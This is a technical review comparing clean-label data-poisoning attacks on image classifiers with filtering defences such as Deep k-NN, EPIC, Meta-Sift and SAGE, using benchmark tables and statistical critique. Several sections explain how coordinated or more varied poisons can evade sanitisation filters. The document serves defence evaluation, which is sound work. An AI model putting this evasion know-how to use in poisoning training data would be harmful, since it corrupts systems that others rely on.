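Random crops and flips cut the success rate of convex polytope by more than three-quarters, though they are not usually considered a defence against poisoning. The last row matters for attacks on physical objects, because an attacker who wants a classifier to miss a particular car cannot choose the camera's angle. The one change that helped an attack was training the feature extractor on a separate dataset. Convex polytope then always succeeded, while feature collision mostly failed.

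### The benchmark's settings and results

The benchmark always uses a perturbation bound of 8. For transfer learning on CIFAR-10, it uses a frozen feature extractor and 25 poisons among 2,500 images, a setup that Xu and colleagues later used. The attacker has a copy of one ResNet-18 extractor. In half of the tests, the victim uses that same extractor. In the others, the victim uses a different image network, either VGG11 or MobileNetV2, and the benchmark averages the two results. For training from scratch, the attacker prepares 500 poisons with a ResNet-18. Victims using each of the three architectures then make 200 passes through the 50,000 training images, with random crops and flips.

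The results for the single-target attacks on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

| Attack | Transfer, model known | Transfer, model unknown | From scratch, ResNet-18 | From scratch, MobileNetV2 | From scratch, VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 45% | 25% | 8% |

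Bullseye polytope was by far the strongest attack in transfer learning but almost useless against a CIFAR-10 model trained from scratch. On Tiny ImageNet, also trained from scratch, it succeeded in 44% of trials and gradient matching in 32%, but with 25 trials each, that is only 11 successes against 8. A tester who uses a single attack can easily pick one that fails in the chosen setting.

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues also keep an online leaderboard, and anyone who enters a new attack must publish the poisoned datasets so that others can check the result. The published figures do not all agree. The paper's appendix gives 16% for feature collision and 24% for convex polytope with a known model, but the main results give 22% and 33%. The leaderboard lists 32% for feature collision against an unknown model on Tiny ImageNet, but the paper gives 2% in two places, so 32% is probably an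 error.

### What the attacker knows about the model

Bullseye polytope's success rate fell from 85% to 8.5% when the victim used a different network from the attacker's, and from 100% to 10.5% on Tiny ImageNet. The target may not lie among the poisons in another network's feature space. Gradient matching's success rate also fell across architectures, from 45% on ResNet-18 to 8% on VGG11.

That 8% probably reflects poisons made for the wrong network rather than any resistance to poisoning in VGG networks. Xu and colleagues attacked VGG-13, which is slightly deeper than the benchmark's VGG network, assuming the attacker knew the architecture. With gradient matching and two different poison classes, the success rates were 9% and 22% on the hardest targets, 97% and 78% on targets of medium difficulty, and 100% on the easiest. These figures are rough, since they are all multiples of 1/32, as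 they would be with four targets per group and eight victim models per target, but most are far above 8%.

An attacker who does not know the architecture can prepare poisons using several networks. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this in transfer learning with 250 poisons among the 2,500 images, a very high poisoning rate of 10%. Feature-collision poisons made with one network succeeded against unknown networks in 17% of trials, while those made with several networks succeeded in 69%. Using several networks reduced success against the known network from 93% to 79%. For convex polytope poisons, it raised success against unknown networks from 5% to 37%. The benchmark's low success rates against unknown networks therefore apply to an attacker who prepared with only one network, and a defender cannot assume that attackers will be limited in this way.

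### Why a poisoning rate of 1% can mean different things

Papers usually report the attacker's budget as a poisoning rate, so readers may assume that any two experiments at 1% are comparable. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this assumption by increasing the number of poisons and the size of the training set together, keeping the rate at 1%. They used setups modelled on the original papers and ran about 50 trials at each size.

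| Training images | Poisons | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 46% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 63% | 88% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 76% | 76% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 78% | 26% |

Convex polytope appears twice as strong as feature collision with 500 images, but feature collision appears three times as strong with 50,000. The pattern changed again when the experiment was repeated under the benchmark's own transfer-learning conditions. Feature collision's success rate varied between 2% and 23% with no clear trend, while convex polytope's rose to 33% at 25 poisons and fell to 4% at 500.

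A likely reason is that enlarging the dataset at a fixed poisoning rate gives the attacker more poisons but also gives the victim more clean images, some of which resemble the target and hold the decision boundary in place. These effects need not cancel, and the balance between them differs from attack to attack. With the training set fixed at 2,500 images and a known model, only the first effect applies. In that setting, increasing the number of poisons from 25 to 250 raised the success rate of feature collision from 22% to 93% and that of convex polytope from 33% to 49%.

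The poisoning rate also doesn't show how much of the poison class the attacker controls, so an attacker with a lower rate can be more powerful in this respect. On CIFAR-10, a rate of 1% gives the attacker a tenth of the poison class. Tiny ImageNet has only 500 images per class, so the benchmark's 250 poisons are 0.25% of the training set but half of the poison class.

To find out how much of a class an outsider could realistically control, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the name of each CIFAR-10 class and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied between 5 images (for "frog") and 14 (for "dog"). One big source could therefore contribute at most about a tenth of a class to a dataset collected this way, nowhere near half. In a dataset with 1,000 equal classes, a tenth of one class is a poisoning rate of 0.01%. Readers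 can calculate both the share of the class and the poisoning rate if a paper gives the number of poisons, the size of the training set and the size of the poison class.

### Undefended success rates in later papers

Recent papers report much higher rates for some of the same attacks. The closest comparison is gradient matching against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned.

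| Experiment | Perturbation bound | Passes through the data | Targets | Success without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | 8 | 200 | 100 random pairs | 45% |
| Han and colleagues | 8 | 200 | 20 pairs | 75% |
| Han and colleagues | 16 | 200 | 20 pairs | 95% |
| Han and colleagues | 22 | 200 | 20 pairs | 100% |
| Xu and colleagues | not compared here | 40 | 100 aeroplanes, nine poison classes each | 79% |

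The higher bounds explain the 95% and 100%, because larger pixel changes make the attack stronger. But the 45% and 75% were both measured at a bound of 8, and Han and colleagues adopted the benchmark's attack settings, number of poisons, architecture and length of training. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, so some unreported difference in the attack code or the training probably contributed. Xu and colleagues trained for a fifth as long and attacked only aeroplanes, so their 79% is not directly comparable with the other results.

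In transfer learning, bullseye polytope succeeded in 85% of trials in the benchmark and in all 20 trials at the same bound in the experiment by Han and colleagues. Both had a poisoning rate of 1%, but the benchmark used 25 poisons among 2,500 images, while Han and colleagues used 500 among 50,000. Clean ResNet-18 models reached an accuracy of about 80% in the benchmark's transfer setting, compared with about 94.6% for Han and colleagues' undefended models, so the two research teams mean quite different tasks by "transfer learning". Feature collision was weak in both, succeeding in 22% of trials in the benchmark and in 15% to 35% of those by Han and colleagues, depending on the bound.

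An attack's success rate against a defence is meaningful only when compared with the undefended rate from the same experiment, because no single paper's figure is the attack's true success rate.

### Testing a defence against an attack that already fails

A defence has to save at least six targets to pass the 5% threshold, so the attack's success rate without a defence limits what a test can show. Bullseye polytope with a known model captures six targets in about seven trials on average. With an unknown model it needs about 71 trials, and a defender who ran only 20 would expect to see one or two successes without any defence. A 0% success rate with the defence in place would then be very weak evidence that it works.

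A defence that stops a weak attack in many trials may still fail against a stronger one. Han and colleagues tested Meta-Sift, a filter that ranks training images by how trustworthy they appear and, in this test, discarded the lowest 1,000. Gradient matching still succeeded in 20% of trials at a perturbation bound of 8, 40% at 16 and 60% at 22. The rise from 4 to 12 successes in 20 trials is unlikely to be chance ($p\approx0.02$), though it is the clearest such trend among several filters. Deep k-NN and EPIC showed no rise over the same range. Larger pixel changes make poisons more effective but can also make them easier to find, and Deep k-NN caught more of them at the higher bounds. A filter must be tested at several attack strengths to learn which effect is larger.

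Weak attacks can make networks and defences look more robust than they are, as happened with training from scratch. By 2017, researchers had concluded from the attacks then available that neural networks resisted poisoning better than other learning algorithms. *MetaPoison* (2020) then presented, by its own account, the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from random weights. The benchmark's results help explain the earlier conclusion, since feature collision failed on all 100 targets when a ResNet-18 was trained from scratch. A filter tested in that setting against feature collision alone would have appeared to give complete protection even if it did nothing.

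### Why success against known attacks is not enough

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) point out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that a defence that stops every attack a researcher tries on a clean dataset may still fail against the next one, because the space of possible attacks is almost unlimited. They also assume that the attacker knows the defender's algorithm and the clean training data. Security researchers generally consider it bad practice to rely on secrecy, and a determined attacker can often work out how a system was built.

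Their alternative is to bound the damage from every attack of a given size at once. Suppose that a defender has $n$ clean points, the attacker adds $\alpha n$ poisons, and a filter keeps only the points in a set $S$. For any model weights $\theta$, define

$$U(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\alpha\max_{(x,y)\in S}\ell(\theta;x,y),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one point. The paper writes ε for $\alpha$, which is nearly the poisoning rate but counts poisons per clean point instead of per training point. The first term is the average loss on the clean data. The second is the most that the poisons can add, because every poison that survives the filter lies in $S$ and so has at most the loss of the worst point in $S$. Training looks for the weights with the lowest total loss, so the loss after training cannot exceed $U(\theta)$ for any $\theta$ the defender cares to try.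 Finding a $\theta$ with a low $U$ therefore gives a limit that holds for attacks nobody has invented yet. To apply the limit to test data, the defender has to assume that training and test loss are close, and that the filter does not remove much of importance from the clean data.

Steinhardt and colleagues first applied this to an idealised filter that knows the true centre of each class and removes points far from it. On two image tasks, one of them the dog-and-fish task, none of their attacks pushed the error above 4%, even with 30% poisoned data, and the bounds showed that no attack could push it above 7% on one task and 10% on the other. On film reviews, an attack with only 3% poisons raised the error from 12% to 23%. In practice, a defender has to estimate the class centres from data that already contain the poisons. When the task was to tell handwritten ones from sevens, 30% poisons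 moved the estimated centres far enough to raise the error to 40%, although the bound with the true centres was 7%.

These attacks were indiscriminate, and a limit on average error does little to protect a particular image. An error rate of 4% on 10,000 test images allows 400 mistakes, and a targeted attacker needs only one. The argument about untested attacks applies fully to targeted attacks, as does the warning about filters that learn what is normal from poisoned data.

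### Stronger attacks on data-cleaning defences

A year later, the same three researchers tested the problem directly. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, chose five filters that cover most of the common ideas about what makes a training point suspicious:

- its distance from the centre of its class
- its distance from that centre along the line joining the two class centres
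- a high loss under a model trained on all the data
- a poor fit to the main directions in which the data vary
- its distance from its nearest neighbours

In one study, anomaly-detection filters stopped every existing attack tested, but three new attacks designed with the filters in mind could evade all of them. With the filters in place, adding 3% poisoned data raised a linear classifier's error from 3% to 24% on a spam-detection dataset and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. In broad terms, the attacks succeeded because the poisoned points supported one another and because the attacker designed them to pass the filters. Anomaly detectors generally assume that odd points arise independently, as measurement errors do, but an attacker can coordinate the poisoned points so that each one looks ordinary.

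Koh and colleagues also found that stronger regularisation can make a model more vulnerable, even though it limits the influence of any single training point. They warned that testing only against basic attacks "might give a false sense of security".

These error rates do not measure the success of attacks on a single target. They come from attackers who added new points to datasets for linear models and could place them anywhere the filter allowed, even where a human expert would have found them odd. Evasion is harder for a clean-label attacker on CIFAR-10, who has to start from real bird photographs, stay within the perturbation bound and cope with a deep network whose final weights are hard to predict. However, this attacker has to change only one prediction, which leaves more freedom to make the poisons inconspicuous. The weakness of the filters does carry over, because defences against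 single-target attacks use the same signals, usually computed from a network's features or gradients. A filter tested only on attacks designed without it in mind has not been tested on attacks designed to evade it, which is the kind that defeated five other filters in Koh and colleagues' study.

### Which defences have faced an adaptive attack

Few defences have been tested against adaptive attacks. Schwarzschild and colleagues described such attacks as "relatively unexplored" in 2021, and the 2022 survey by Cinà and colleagues found the same gap.

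Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) reported in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* that their nearest-neighbour filter detected over 99% of the feature collision and convex polytope poisons on CIFAR-10, and concluded that it could annul the clean-label attacks of the time. Both attacks were older than the filter and were not designed to avoid it. Aghakhani and colleagues later ran a newer attack, bullseye polytope, against the same filter and against one based on distance from the class centre. This test is useful, but it is not adaptive because the attack's objective contains no term for either defence.

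Even without adaptation, the detection rate fell sharply when the setup changed. When Han and colleagues ran Deep k-NN against feature collision in 2026, it found on average 34 of the 500 poisons (7%) at a perturbation bound of 8 and 115 (23%) at a bound of 22. Their experiment did not exactly repeat the original, but it shows that a detection rate of 99% under one set of conditions may not hold under another.

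*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), which introduced the EPIC filter, notes that stronger attacks can easily break defences that look for outliers, either by placing poisons close together or by optimising them to escape detection. An attacker who knows that EPIC looks for isolated gradients would want to make the poisons' gradients less isolated. The filter's results against standard attacks do not show how well it would work against such an attacker.

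*Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes a clean-label attack on a single test sample, designed for victims that use adversarial training, a defence in which the victim trains on images altered to mislead the network. The attacker alters a small fraction of the training data and aims to leave overall performance intact. Adversarial training was designed to counter adversarial examples, so there was no particular reason to expect it to withstand poisoning.

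Han and colleagues discuss adaptive attacks on their own filter, SAGE, but leave the experiments to future work. They see two obstacles for an attacker, who would normally not have the weights of the network SAGE uses to compare images or know which examples an expert will verify. They call this part of their threat model, not a guarantee. Neither obstacle protects the filter if the attacker makes the poisons less alike, because the filter relies on hidden poisons resembling verified ones. The attack success rate of at most 5% that they report on CIFAR-10 after filtering therefore applies to attackers who do not try this.

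Evading a filter may also weaken the attack. Han and colleagues expect that more varied poisons would each be less effective, in which case an adaptive attack could get past the filter and still miss the target. Running the adaptive attack with and without the defence can separate these two effects. Suppose the standard attack succeeds 90% of the time without the filter and 5% with it, while the adaptive attack succeeds 40% of the time in both conditions. The filter doesn't stop the adaptive attack, but it reduces the attacker's best success rate from 90% to 40%. The residual success to report is therefore 40%. A low success rate is stronger evidence for a defence when the attack is adaptive than when it is standard, but it still depends on the attack designer's skill and effort. The paper should therefore describe how much tuning the adaptive attack received and what its designer knew about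 the defence.

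## Experiments with defences that remove suspected poisons

If a defender deletes the poisons before training, they can't make the model misclassify the target as the poison class. The difficulty is telling 500 subtly altered bird photographs from 4,500 untouched ones. Researchers have tested four filters, Deep k-NN, EPIC, Meta-Sift and SAGE, against the same attacks. The filters rely on different clues to identify poisons.

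### How the filters choose what to delete

Deep k-NN finds, for each training image, the $k$ images with the closest features, and deletes the image if its label is not the most common one among them. This suits feature collision, because a poison labelled "bird" has mostly aeroplanes as neighbours. Peri and colleagues reason that $k$ should be more than twice the number of poisons, so that poisons near the target cannot form a majority in each other's neighbourhoods. The defender does not know that number, so the researchers recommend a $k$ between one and two times the size of a class. In the tests that gave their detection rate of over 99%, the filter deleted 0.6% of the clean images for feature collision and 4.3% for convex polytope. They warn that the filter may work less well if an attack does not place its poisons among images of the target's class.

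EPIC filters the training data during training. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman introduced it in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, where they searched 500 poisons for the smallest subset that could carry out the attack alone, which they call the effective poisons. For gradient matching against a network trained from scratch, this subset contained only about 8% of the poisons, or 40 images. For bullseye polytope in transfer learning, it contained about 90%. They argue that when the gradient covers every layer, small pixel changes can bring only a few images' gradients close to the target's. Each effective poison starts from a different photograph and approaches the target's gradient along its own path, so early in training its gradient resembles neither those of other bird images nor those of other poisons. The ineffective poisons stay together in large groups, and EPIC exploits this difference.

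1. Train on all the data for a warm-up period, which is 10 to 30 passes when training from scratch.
2. For every image, compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the input of the last layer, a cheap substitute for the full gradient.
3. In each class, pick a set of representative images, called medoids, so that every image has a medoid with a similar gradient. The medoids make up 10% to 30% of the data.
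4. Assign each image to its nearest medoid, and delete the medoids that attract no image except themselves.
5. Train on the remaining images for a few passes, then return to step 2.

Yang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much these deletions can change the training loss. The theorem covers the model's overall performance and gives no guarantee about the target.

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, set out to solve a different problem. Many defences need a small set of images that are certainly clean, and Meta-Sift tries to find one inside a poisoned dataset. It assumes that a model trained only on clean images will predict poisons badly, so it looks for the part $B$ of the data that makes the loss on everything else as high as possible:

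$$\max_{B}\ \sum_{i\notin B}\mathcal{L}(\theta_B;x_i,y_i)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta_B\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{j\in B}\mathcal{L}(\theta;x_j,y_j).$$

There are too many possible splits to try them all, so a small second network gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 according to its loss, and the two networks adjust to each other during a single pass through the data. The defender repeats this from several random starts, averages the weights over cropped, rotated and blurred copies of each image, and keeps the highest-ranked images in each class. On CIFAR-10, the top 1,000 images contained no poisons under any of twelve attacks, including feature collision. Han and colleagues used the method to delete the lowest-ranked images. Zeng and colleagues did not design it for that purpose, and a ranking can be reliable at the top even if the poisons are not concentrated at the bottom.

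SAGE, Han and colleagues' own filter, starts from a few images whose status an expert has established. For CIFAR-10 there are 22 of them: two clean images from each of the ten classes, and two confirmed poisons. A network trained on CIFAR-100 to place images with the same label close together turns each image $i$ into a list of 256 numbers, $z_i$. The similarity of two images, $\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)$, is the cosine of the angle between their lists. SAGE then gives image $i$ the score

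$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in G}e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)}\,g_j}{\sum_{j\in G}e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)}},$$

where $G$ is the set of 22 verified images, $g_j$ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, and $\tau$ sets how much more the most similar images count. The score is a weighted share of poisons among the verified images, and SAGE deletes every image that scores 0.5 or more.

This vote includes two poisons and 20 clean images, so a suspect has to resemble the poisons clearly more than it resembles the clean images. If its similarity is $s_p$ to each poison and $s_c$ to each clean image, SAGE deletes it when $2e^{\tau s_p}\ge 20e^{\tau s_c}$, which means $s_p-s_c\ge(\ln 10)/\tau$. With $\tau=13$, the value Han and colleagues report for lists of 256 numbers, the margin is 0.18. Another table in the same paper gives $\tau=3.5$ for what should be the same network, which would raise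 the margin to 0.66. Han and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, and anyone rebuilding the filter would need to know which value is right.

The clean examples have to cover all the classes. When Han and colleagues drew them at random instead of taking two per class, SAGE needed about five verified poisons to catch a similar number of poisons as before, and it deleted about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

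Finding even two poisons may take a lot of work. At a poisoning rate of 1%, an inspector who never made a mistake would have to examine 200 random images on average. But when Zeng and colleagues gave 16 small poisoned datasets to 48 people from data-labelling companies, these inspectors missed over 86% of the poisons that changed only pixels (all of them backdoors) and wrongly flagged 9% of the clean images. If 1% of CIFAR-10 were poisoned, an inspector with those error rates would have to examine about 1,400 images to find two poisons, and more than 98% of the images they flagged would be clean. Han and colleagues therefore assume a slower forensic examination. They did not test what happens when an image verified as clean is actually a poison.

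### Why few poisons are hard to detect

Many older filters look for a group of images that differs from the rest of its class, and smaller groups are harder to detect. The easiest of these filters to analyse is spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Madry proposed in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). The defender takes the features of all images in a class, finds the direction in which they vary most, and deletes the images that lie furthest out along it. Detection works when the average poison and the average clean image are far apart relative to the spread within each group.

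How far apart depends on the number of poisons. Let $\alpha$ be the share of poisons in the class, $d$ the distance between the two averages, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of both groups along the line that joins them. The total variance along that line is

$$\sigma^2+\alpha(1-\alpha)\,d^2.$$

The second term is the poisons' contribution. If the features vary equally in every direction, sampling noise aside, any $d$ above zero makes this line the direction of greatest variance. Real features vary much more in some directions than in others, because birds differ in pose, background and species. The poisons dominate only if their term exceeds the largest natural variance, $\lambda$, which requires $d$ to be greater than roughly $\sqrt{\lambda/(\alpha(1-\alpha))}$. Among 5,000 birds, this threshold is $3.3\sqrt\lambda$ for 500 poisons, $10\sqrt\lambda$ for 50 and $32\sqrt\lambda$ for five. An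 attacker limited to small pixel changes is unlikely to move the poisons' features that far, and has no reason to.

Filters that split a class into two clusters and delete the smaller one have the same weakness. If only five of 5,000 bird images are poisons, the split is more likely to separate birds in flight from birds on the ground than poisons from clean images.

A large group of poisons can also escape a filter if it is too similar to the clean images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of spectral signatures on classes with 100 poisons among 800 images. The filter flagged 135 images per class. Choosing that many at random would catch about 17 poisons, but for most pairs of classes the filter caught none, because the averages of the poisoned and clean images were too close together. Spectral signatures did better when Yang and colleagues tested it against gradient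 matching with 500 poisons, reducing the attack's success rate from 45% to 10%. A filter based on clustering reduced it to 11%. These filters can therefore work when poisons make up a tenth of a class, but the results do not show that they would work against 50 poisons.

When a training set contains few poisons, most of the images a filter flags are also likely to be clean, even if the filter recognises each poison as well as it would among many. For example, a filter that catches 90% of poisons and wrongly flags 1% of clean images will flag more clean images than poisons if 1% or less of the training set is poisoned.

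| Poisons in 50,000 images | Poisons caught | Clean images deleted | Share of deleted images that are poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 495 | 48% |
| 50 | 45 | 500 | 8% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 500 | 0.9% |

The defender sees only the list of flagged images, and in the last two rows that list looks much the same as it would for a clean dataset. The spectral signatures method also needs an estimate of the number of poisons. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020), which adapts the method to programs, explicitly treats the poisoned share as a number the defender has to assume.

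Deep k-NN does not need the poisons to form a visible group. When there are fewer poisons, clean neighbours outvote them more easily, and the defence worked with five poisons among 500 images in tests by Peri and colleagues. It fails when a poison's nearest neighbours share its label. EPIC looks for isolated poisons, so it should not need many either. SAGE, however, needs somebody to find two poisons first. If there were only five among 50,000 images, an inspector who made no mistakes would expect to examine about 17,000 before finding the second.

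An attacker cannot shrink the group of poisons indefinitely, because those that remain must still change the model's behaviour. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) observes that attacks seem to fail when the poisoning rate is too low or too high. It proposes a statistical test with a proved limit on how many poisons it misses, and applies the test to gradient matching. Poisoning rates are dangerous for a defender when the filter fails but the attack still works.

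### The filters against the same three attacks

Han and colleagues ran all four filters against feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching, with 500 poisons in CIFAR-10 and 20 trials per setting. The victim used transfer learning for the first two attacks and trained from scratch for gradient matching. They also tested Confusion Training, a filter that adds deliberately mislabelled clean images so that the model can learn little except the poisons, which makes the poisons detectable. Each cell shows the attack success rate, followed by the model's accuracy.

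| Attack and perturbation bound | No defence | SAGE | Deep k-NN | Meta-Sift | EPIC | Confusion Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, 8 | 15% / 94.6 | 0% / 92.6 | 0% / 93.9 | 15% / 92.3 | 0% / 94.7 | 5% / 94.7 |
| Feature collision, 16 | 25% / 94.6 | 0% / 93.9 | 10% / 94.3 | 25% / 92.6 | 0% / 94.7 | 5% / 94.5 |
| Feature collision, 22 | 35% / 94.6 | 0% / 94.3 | 10% / 94.8 | 35% / 92.6 | 0% / 94.7 | 20% / 94.2 |
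| Bullseye polytope, 8 | 100% / 94.6 | 0% / 93.7 | 20% / 94.7 | 25% / 91.6 | 10% / 94.7 | 45% / 94.2 |
| Bullseye polytope, 16 | 100% / 94.6 | 0% / 93.8 | 0% / 93.9 | 35% / 92.4 | 15% / 94.6 | 70% / 93.3 |
| Bullseye polytope, 22 | 95% / 94.6 | 0% / 94.3 | 10% / 94.8 | 40% / 92.6 | 0% / 94.7 | 25% / 95.0 |
| Gradient matching, 8 | 75% / 94.9 | 0–5% / 89.8 | 10% / 89.7 | 20% / 89.1 | 10% / 87.9 | 10% / 90.4 |
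| Gradient matching, 16 | 95% / 94.9 | 5% / 89.9 | 10% / 90.1 | 40% / 89.5 | 5% / 87.9 | 15% / 90.5 |
| Gradient matching, 22 | 100% / 94.9 | 0–5% / 90.3 | 5% / 89.9 | 60% / 88.4 | 5% / 88.1 | 15% / 91.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, bullseye polytope, 8 | 30% / 61.5 | 10% / 61.7 | 20% / 55.8 | 50% / 58.7 | 30% / 55.7 | 25% / 60.3 |

The next table shows how many poisons each filter caught and, after the slash, how many images it deleted in total. The figures are averages over the same 20 trials. The paper gives none for Confusion Training. CIFAR-10 had 500 poisons and Tiny ImageNet had 250.

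| Attack and perturbation bound | SAGE | Deep k-NN | Meta-Sift | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, 8 | 490 / 995 | 34 / 221 | 37 / 1,000 | 388 / 9,192 |
| Feature collision, 16 | 497 / 769 | 85 / 273 | 42 / 1,000 | 454 / 9,190 |
| Feature collision, 22 | 496 / 831 | 115 / 303 | 30 / 1,000 | 374 / 9,196 |
| Bullseye polytope, 8 | 500 / 847 | 65 / 252 | 70 / 1,000 | 448 / 9,243 |
| Bullseye polytope, 16 | 496 / 832 | 176 / 363 | 84 / 1,000 | 481 / 9,237 |
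| Bullseye polytope, 22 | 500 / 858 | 219 / 406 | 105 / 1,000 | 427 / 9,290 |
| Gradient matching, 8 | 482 / 844 | 19 / 205 | 24 / 1,000 | 58 / 19,405 |
| Gradient matching, 16 | 480 / 897 | 39 / 225 | 51 / 1,000 | 60 / 20,174 |
| Gradient matching, 22 | 496 / 827 | 56 / 242 | 59 / 1,000 | 57 / 20,002 |
| Tiny ImageNet, bullseye polytope, 8 | 126 / 187 | 78 / 220 | 3 / 1,000 | 87 / 40,036 |

On CIFAR-10, SAGE caught at least 96% of the poisons in every setting and stopped nearly every attack. Unlike the other filters, it was given two confirmed poisons of the kind it had to detect. Meta-Sift caught more poisons than the ten that deleting 1,000 images at random would have removed, but never more than 105, and it did not change the success rate of feature collision. EPIC did well in transfer learning, where it deleted 18% of the images and caught 75% to 96% of the poisons without reducing accuracy.

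None of the filters worked as well on Tiny ImageNet. SAGE caught 126 of 250 poisons, and the attack success rate fell from 30% to 10%, but with 20 trials that difference could be chance. Han and colleagues suggest that the attack needs a large share of its poisons to survive. EPIC deleted 40,036 of the 100,000 images and caught 87 poisons, fewer than the 100 or so that random deletion would have caught. The attack succeeded as often as before.

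### How could the attack fail with most of its poisons in place?

Against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, Deep k-NN and EPIC each left at least 88% of the poisons in the training set, and EPIC caught fewer than a third as many as random deletion would have. Even so, the attack's success rate fell from 75–100% to 5–10% with either filter.

One possible explanation, based on the theory behind EPIC, is that the few poisons the filters removed were the effective ones. This accounts for EPIC's low count rather well. Ineffective poisons are in large groups, which EPIC keeps, so in theory it should remove about 40 effective poisons and keep most of the other 460. It removed 57 to 60 poisons in the experiments. Random deletion at a bound of 8 would have removed many more poisons in total but only about 16 of the effective ones.

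This explanation fits Deep k-NN much less well. At a bound of 8 it removed 19 poisons on average, which is fewer than half of 40 even if all 19 were effective. Yang and colleagues did not establish whether removing half of the effective poisons is enough to stop an attack. There is also no obvious reason why a vote among neighbours should pick out the effective poisons, since at different points in training they lay among the birds, among images of the target's class or on the boundary between the two. Yang and colleagues also tested Deep k-NN on 100 poisoned datasets with 40 passes of training. It reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 25% to 21%, and accuracy from 92.5% to 91.9%. A filter that reliably found the effective poisons should have reduced the success rate further.

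The other explanation, already raised for Deep k-NN, is that the defended models were trained differently from the undefended ones. This is an inference from the tables, and Han and colleagues do not report it. In the gradient-matching tests, all the defended models had an accuracy of 88% to 91%, compared with 95% without a defence, and the loss depended little on how many images the filter deleted. At a bound of 8, Meta-Sift deleted about five times as many images as Deep k-NN, but its accuracy was less than one point lower. The comparison is even clearer on Tiny ImageNet, where SAGE deleted 187 images and Deep k-NN 220, but the resulting models reached 61.7% and 55.8% respectively. The choice of some 200 images out of 100,000 is unlikely to explain a difference of six points.

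Han and colleagues' tests on backdoors, in which they trained every model from scratch on CIFAR-10 with the same recipe, support the same conclusion. SAGE lowered accuracy by 2.4 points against one attack and by at most half a point against the other three. Confusion Training kept accuracy at 94% to 95% against those three, compared with around 90% to 91% in the gradient-matching tests. The recipe for the backdoor tests gradually lowers the learning rate, the size of the training steps, as is usual. The description of training after filtering in the gradient-matching tests includes a learning rate of 0.1 but no such reduction. Networks trained at a constant rate of 0.1 tend to end up several points less accurate, which may explain the difference, but the rate could equally have been reduced without this being described.

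Changes in training can weaken the attack. When Yang and colleagues trained undefended models for 40 passes instead of 200, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 92.5% and the success rate of gradient matching fell from 45% to 25%. With a perturbation bound of 16, however, gradient matching still succeeded on 90% of targets after 40 passes. Han and colleagues measured a 95% success rate at that bound, and shorter training alone would not be enough to reduce it to 10%.

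A single change that affected all the defended models equally cannot be the full explanation either. At a bound of 22, Deep k-NN caught 56 poisons and Meta-Sift 59, and their models differed by only 1.5 points in accuracy. But the attack succeeded in one of 20 trials with Deep k-NN and in 12 of 20 with Meta-Sift, a gap that would be very unlikely to arise by chance ($p\approx0.0004$). Either Deep k-NN removed poisons that mattered more, or each defence came with its own training code.

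On balance, the effective-poison theory better explains EPIC's results, and a difference in training better explains those of Deep k-NN. Deleting so many images lowers accuracy by itself, which is enough to explain EPIC's accuracy. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the version that uses 30% of the data as medoids reached 87.1%, close to the 88% in Han and colleagues' tables. For Deep k-NN, the missing run with the filter switched off would help to settle the matter, as would training with the undefended code on a dataset with only those 19 or so poisons removed.

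The paper has no random-removal control either, but Peri and colleagues ran one. Deleting 10% of the images at random stopped 12.5% of feature-collision attacks and 33.2% of convex-polytope attacks. The second figure is higher, probably because each convex-polytope attack used only five poisons, and random deletion of 10% removes at least one of five in 41% of cases. Some attacks may also have failed by chance when the model was retrained, since Peri and colleagues tested only sets of poisons that had already succeeded once. Chance failures also affect a filter's results, so the random control is a fairer baseline than assuming that every attack would otherwise succeed.

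A similar question arises for Bullseye polytope in transfer learning, though this time accuracy stayed at 94.7%. At a bound of 8, Deep k-NN caught only 65 of the 500 poisons, but the attack's success rate dropped from 100% to 20%. The count of effective poisons may help explain the drop. If the smallest working subset contains 90% of the poisons, an attack that loses 13% of them may no longer have enough.

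### EPIC's results in three papers

Researchers have independently tested EPIC more often than most filters, and their results vary widely. Besides the tests by Han and colleagues, *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) compares EPIC with its own defence, which uses a compressing network to redraw every training image.

| Attack and training | Tested by | No defence | With EPIC | Trials |
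|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, from scratch | Yang and colleagues | 45% | 1% | 100 |
| | Han and colleagues, bound of 8 | 75% | 10% | 20 |
| | Branch and colleagues | 44% | 10% | not given |
| Bullseye polytope, frozen features | Yang and colleagues | 86% | 1% | 100 |
| | Han and colleagues, bound of 8 | 100% | 10% | 20 |
| Bullseye polytope, all layers trained further | Yang and colleagues | 80% | 0% | 20 |
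| | Branch and colleagues | 46% | 42% | not given |
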